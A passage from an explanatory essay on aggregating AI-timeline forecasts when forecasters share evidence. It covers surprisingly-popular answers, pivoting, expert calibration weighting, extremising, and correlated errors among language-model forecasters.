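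| *r* = 1 (equal weight per cluster) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.6 years |

The reader has to guess *r*. Deciding who belongs to which cluster also takes judgement, though it matters less here. If the three belong with the eight, the answer at *r* = 0.6 is 5.3 years, and if they are unconnected to one another, it is 5.2.

The range around the combined forecast should also be wider. The disagreement between the clusters suggests that a typical forecaster is wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. With *m* effective forecasters, the 95% range runs from the combined forecast divided by 3^(1.96/√*m*) to the combined forecast multiplied by the same factor. Counting twelve independent forecasters would give a range of 1.7 to 5.8 years, while the correct *m* of 3.9 gives a range of 1.7 to 14.6 years.

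Even this range is probably too narrow for AI timelines, because members of different clusters use some of the same data, such as METR's. If the errors of people in different clusters have a correlation of 0.2, *m* falls to 2.6 and the range becomes 1.3 to 19 years.

### Asking forecasters what others will say

According to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), combining many forecasts without knowing how the forecasters' information overlaps may, in the worst case, offer only a limited improvement over picking one at random. But asking one extra question can sometimes supply the missing information about the overlap.

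*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and the share of others they expect to agree, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one more people give than the group predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say "no" and expect to be in the minority. The group therefore overestimates how many people will say "yes", which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

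Suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say "yes" if it weren't. People who know these figures but aren't sure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, it is lower than predicted, so the correct answer must be "no", even though most people said "yes". Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict others' answers, because Prelec and colleagues show that two questions can produce identical votes and confidence levels but have different correct answers.

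Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions show how shared knowledge misleads a majority. Professionals know that most artworks are cheap, and each allows for this. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised this only 10% of the time.

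The method has helped much less with future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested it on American sport and elections:

| Predictions | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, top fifth on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
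| 2018 elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 2018 elections, high scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

These gains could be luck, since the largest is only three or four extra races out of 110. Among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method did worse than a majority vote, at 71.8% against 77.3%. The statistical models of the website FiveThirtyEight beat both methods in all three studies.

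With AI timelines, the method could penalise a cluster for being insular. Suppose 60% of forecasters say that AI will automate AI research by 2030. They mostly read one another, so they expect 90% of all forecasters to agree. The other 40% expect an even split. The average prediction for "yes" is then 74%, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, even though the 60% may have misjudged only how many forecasters agree with them.

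### Pivoting away from what everyone knows

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) describes a method for numerical forecasts called pivoting. Each person gives an estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. Pivoting uses the guesses to separate shared from private information.

Suppose a large group of forecasters all know a public estimate of 3 years. Each also has a private estimate, and these average 9 years. Everyone gives the two equal weight, so the average forecast is 6 years. When they guess what others will forecast, they know the public estimate but not the others' private ones, so they assume those match their own forecast. Their guesses therefore average halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5 years. The forecasts are on average 1.5 years later than the group expected, which suggests that private evidence points to a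 later date than the public estimate.

Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" adds this gap to the average forecast once. Rilling (2024) proposes adding it twice in *Neutral Pivoting*. In a large group the private errors cancel out, so the best estimate in this example is 9 years. The last column shows the results if half the group knows only the public estimate.

| | Everyone has private evidence | Half have private evidence |
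|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 6 years | 4.5 years |
| Average guess about others | 4.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Minimal pivot | 7.5 years | 5.6 years |
| Neutral pivot | 9 years | 6.8 years |
| Best estimate | 9 years | 9 years |

Rilling proves that in large groups of this kind, adding up to twice the gap never gives a higher expected squared error than the plain average. The neutral pivot beat the plain average in all twelve sets of experimental data. It reduced the typical error by 9% when people estimated the calories in pictured food, but by less than 1% for an early round of a basketball tournament. Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot helped less when people were estimating a probability near 0 or 100%. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, use the same two questions to give each person's estimate its own weight.

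Pivoting assumes that private evidence is independent, which is doubtful for a cluster. Suppose all twelve members of a panel know a public estimate of 10 years, and eight of them have also read a mistaken report that gives an estimate of 2 years. The eight forecast 6 years and the other four forecast 10, so the average is 7.3 years. The eight know about the split and guess that the others will average about 7.5 years, while the four, who haven't heard of the report, guess 10. The guesses average 8.3 years, so the minimal pivot moves the forecast to 6.4 years and the neutral pivot moves it to 5.4. The neutral pivot gives an earlier date than any member forecast because it counts the one report as eight independent pieces of evidence.

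Experimenters have tested a similar case by asking people to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. When informed participants had each seen different extra flips, both pivots were clearly more accurate than the average. When they had all seen the same extra flips, the pivots reduced the typical error from 9.3 to 8.5 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

### When the panel's opinion decides the answer

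Some surveys ask what others will say for a different reason, to get an answer that can be scored. The LEAP survey described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute's report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the forum user titotal pointed out that the 23% was the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who would choose that scenario, not the probability that it would happen.

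Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. If the organisers penalise squared errors, as LEAP does, her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Someone who gave rapid progress a 35% chance and expected the panel to be unanimous and right would give the same answer.

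At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others probably had too, so it's unclear what the 23% means. The institute corrected its wording but defended the format, arguing that people may never agree on which scenario came true and that a panel is more trustworthy than any one member. titotal accepted that the institute needs questions it can score and that the report's other findings didn't depend on this one, but he suggested also asking people directly how likely they thought each scenario was.

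LEAP's date for artificial general intelligence has a similar problem, since it depends on when most panellists agree that such AI exists. If most of them make the same mistake, it becomes the official answer, and the scoring rewards people who predicted it. Pivoting, by contrast, uses guesses about other people's estimates to help remove shared information.

### Scoring forecasters on questions that have resolved

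Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a way to weight experts by performance. The experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert earns a high weight if the true values fall between these percentiles about as often as the percentiles imply and the ranges are narrow.

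With ten seed questions, we would expect at most one true value above an expert's 95th percentile. If four are above it, the expert's calibration score is about 0.008. A second expert scores about 0.68, with one true value below the 5th percentile, four between the 5th and the median, five between the median and the 95th, and none above the 95th. The second expert gets about 80 times the weight of the first, before accounting for the width of their ranges.

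That would be too harsh if the ten questions were all about AI benchmarks, because a single surprise could cause all four misses, as may have happened in the XPT. Seed questions for AI timelines should therefore cover several subjects and years. Even then, they would test predictions about benchmarks and revenue rather than automated research.

*A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* provides some support for using past results. In it, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) invited 129 research teams to submit methods for combining 1,182 people's forecasts about economics, politics, climate and sport. The teams were overconfident about their own methods, and almost no feature of a method reliably predicted its accuracy. The main exception was that methods using past outcomes, for example to measure people's earlier errors, were more accurate in politics and climate, but not in economics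 or sport.

Readers can also use past outcomes to recalibrate a group's forecasts. If events that the group gave a 20% chance happened 40% of the time, a reader can treat its next 20% forecast as 40%. This can correct an error that everyone in the group shares, which cluster weights can't do. But it requires many resolved questions of the same kind, and automated AI research has none yet.

### Why shared evidence makes extremising risky

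An average of probabilities is often too cautious when people have different evidence. Two people who start at even odds and each reach 70% from independent evidence should together reach 84%, as calculated earlier. Extremising corrects for this by pushing the average further from 50%.

How far to push depends on the overlap. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes a rule that raises both people's odds to the same power and multiplies the results. A power of 1 treats their evidence as fully independent and gives 84%, while a power of ½ leaves the forecast at 70%. For larger groups, we can convert each probability to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), take the average and multiply it. If people start at even odds and their evidence contains normally distributed errors, the right multiplier is the effective number of forecasters. For twenty people who all say 70%, this gives:

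| Correlation of errors | Multiplier | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

A reader who assumes a correlation of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.8 would be almost certain of something that has a 26% chance of being false. Not extremising at all is safer for a close-knit group.

Pushing an average forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose people would give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 before seeing any evidence, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise this to 30%. Their combined evidence supports a forecast of 62%, but doubling the log-odds of their 30% average would lower it to 16%. The correction has to start from what people believed before they saw the evidence. *Tell Me Why* (2025) cites work by Neyman and Roughgarden on how far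 to extremise when that starting point is known, but forecasters seldom state it when they give timelines.

### Leaving out one source at a time

A reader can test how much a forecast depends on one source by removing everything based on it and checking how far the median moves. For example, the AI Futures Project's six calculations from November 2026 had a median of around September 2027, using the midpoint of each range. Two of the six relied directly on METR's new estimate of Anthropic's progress. Removing those two makes the median less than two months later, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on METR.

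But three of the remaining four also used Anthropic's data. If we leave those out too, only Tom Davidson's model remains. A reader should therefore try leaving out whole organisations as well as individual reports.

Removing forecasters who cite a source is a crude way to test how much the median depends on it, because most of them have other evidence too. Organisers could instead ask people what they would forecast if the source didn't exist, though people often find such conditional forecasts difficult. The source whose removal shifts the median most is the one that most needs checking, but a large shift isn't evidence that the source is wrong, since good evidence ought to change people's minds.

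### Do language models add independent judgement?

Language models can produce forecasts cheaply, but their mistakes tend to be similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors and compares it with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters. All three models it tested, which are now old, overestimated how often events would happen. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models from the same developer.

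In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. These were legal questions with known answers, so the figures may not carry over to forecasting.

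Some models add more to a combined forecast than others. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of five models on 113 forecasting questions, using a score on which always guessing 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination lowered the score by 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 each. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. The ranking is tentative because the study had few questions and gave no margins of error. But the test used actual outcomes, so it measures how much each model adds to accuracy, not just how far it moves the combined forecast.

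Organisers can also try to make models less alike. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that gives each model some shared documents and some that no other model receives, then lets them exchange reasons over two rounds. Even with more varied evidence, the models may still reason in similar ways. The system also gives more weight to more extreme forecasts, on the theory that these reflect stronger evidence, but this could make the combined forecast worse if the models share a mistake.

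People who consult language models could adopt the models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested for this using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. Human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but only about as much as we would expect if people were learning the truth. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule one out.

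A model that forecasts well in general may not forecast automated AI research well. In early 2026, superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasts with theirs. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of the test's questions concern weather, sport and financial data, and that its longer-range questions hadn't resolved. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the point is fair. A model may also repeat the best-known AI timelines if they appeared in its training data or web search results. A reader who wants a second opinion could ask the model for evidence against the cluster's assumptions and then check that evidence.

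### When giving a cluster less weight is a mistake

Forecasters may form a close-knit cluster because they work where the best evidence is. *Wanted: Elite Crowds*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that most of the value in one forecasting system came from a few dozen of its thousands of participants. Giving every social circle equal weight would have lost much of that value.

Cluster weights can even penalise people for learning. When the twenty forecasters in an earlier example read a good report, their average became slightly more accurate, but the formula would cut their total weight from 6.9 to 1.9 because it leaves out changes in individual accuracy. The right weight is also inversely proportional to the squared error, so halving a group's typical error should quadruple its weight.

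The same adjustment changes the example of the twelve timelines. If the eight forecasters who say 2 years have half the typical error of the others, their weight rises from 1.54 to 6.15. The combined forecast then drops from 4.9 years to 3.0, slightly earlier than if the reader had ignored the clusters. So a reader who thinks the eight are twice as accurate can accept that their errors are correlated and still mostly believe them.

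But not every accurate member of the cluster adds useful information. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that choosing the most accurate language models is best when their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, another accurate model may add little. Similarly, a reader might strongly trust a cluster's best forecaster and gain almost nothing from the other seven.

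Down-weighting a cluster's forecasts is most likely to be a mistake when its members have each examined internal data that outsiders can't see, or have done better on resolved questions closely related to the forecast. It is easier to justify when most members rely on one member's model, or when their only advantage is that they spend more time on the subject. AI forecasters often fall between these cases. For example, METR's staff saw evidence from Anthropic that others couldn't, but people who repeat METR's conclusion haven't seen that evidence.

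Without outcomes, a reader can't measure how accurate the eight are or how strongly their errors correlate. She could report how the combined forecast changes with the weights: 3.0 years if the eight are twice as accurate as the others, 4.9 if everyone is equally accurate, and 5.6 if each cluster counts as one person. All three forecasts would be too early if every cluster relied on the same inflated estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and she couldn't detect that by reweighting the twelve forecasts.
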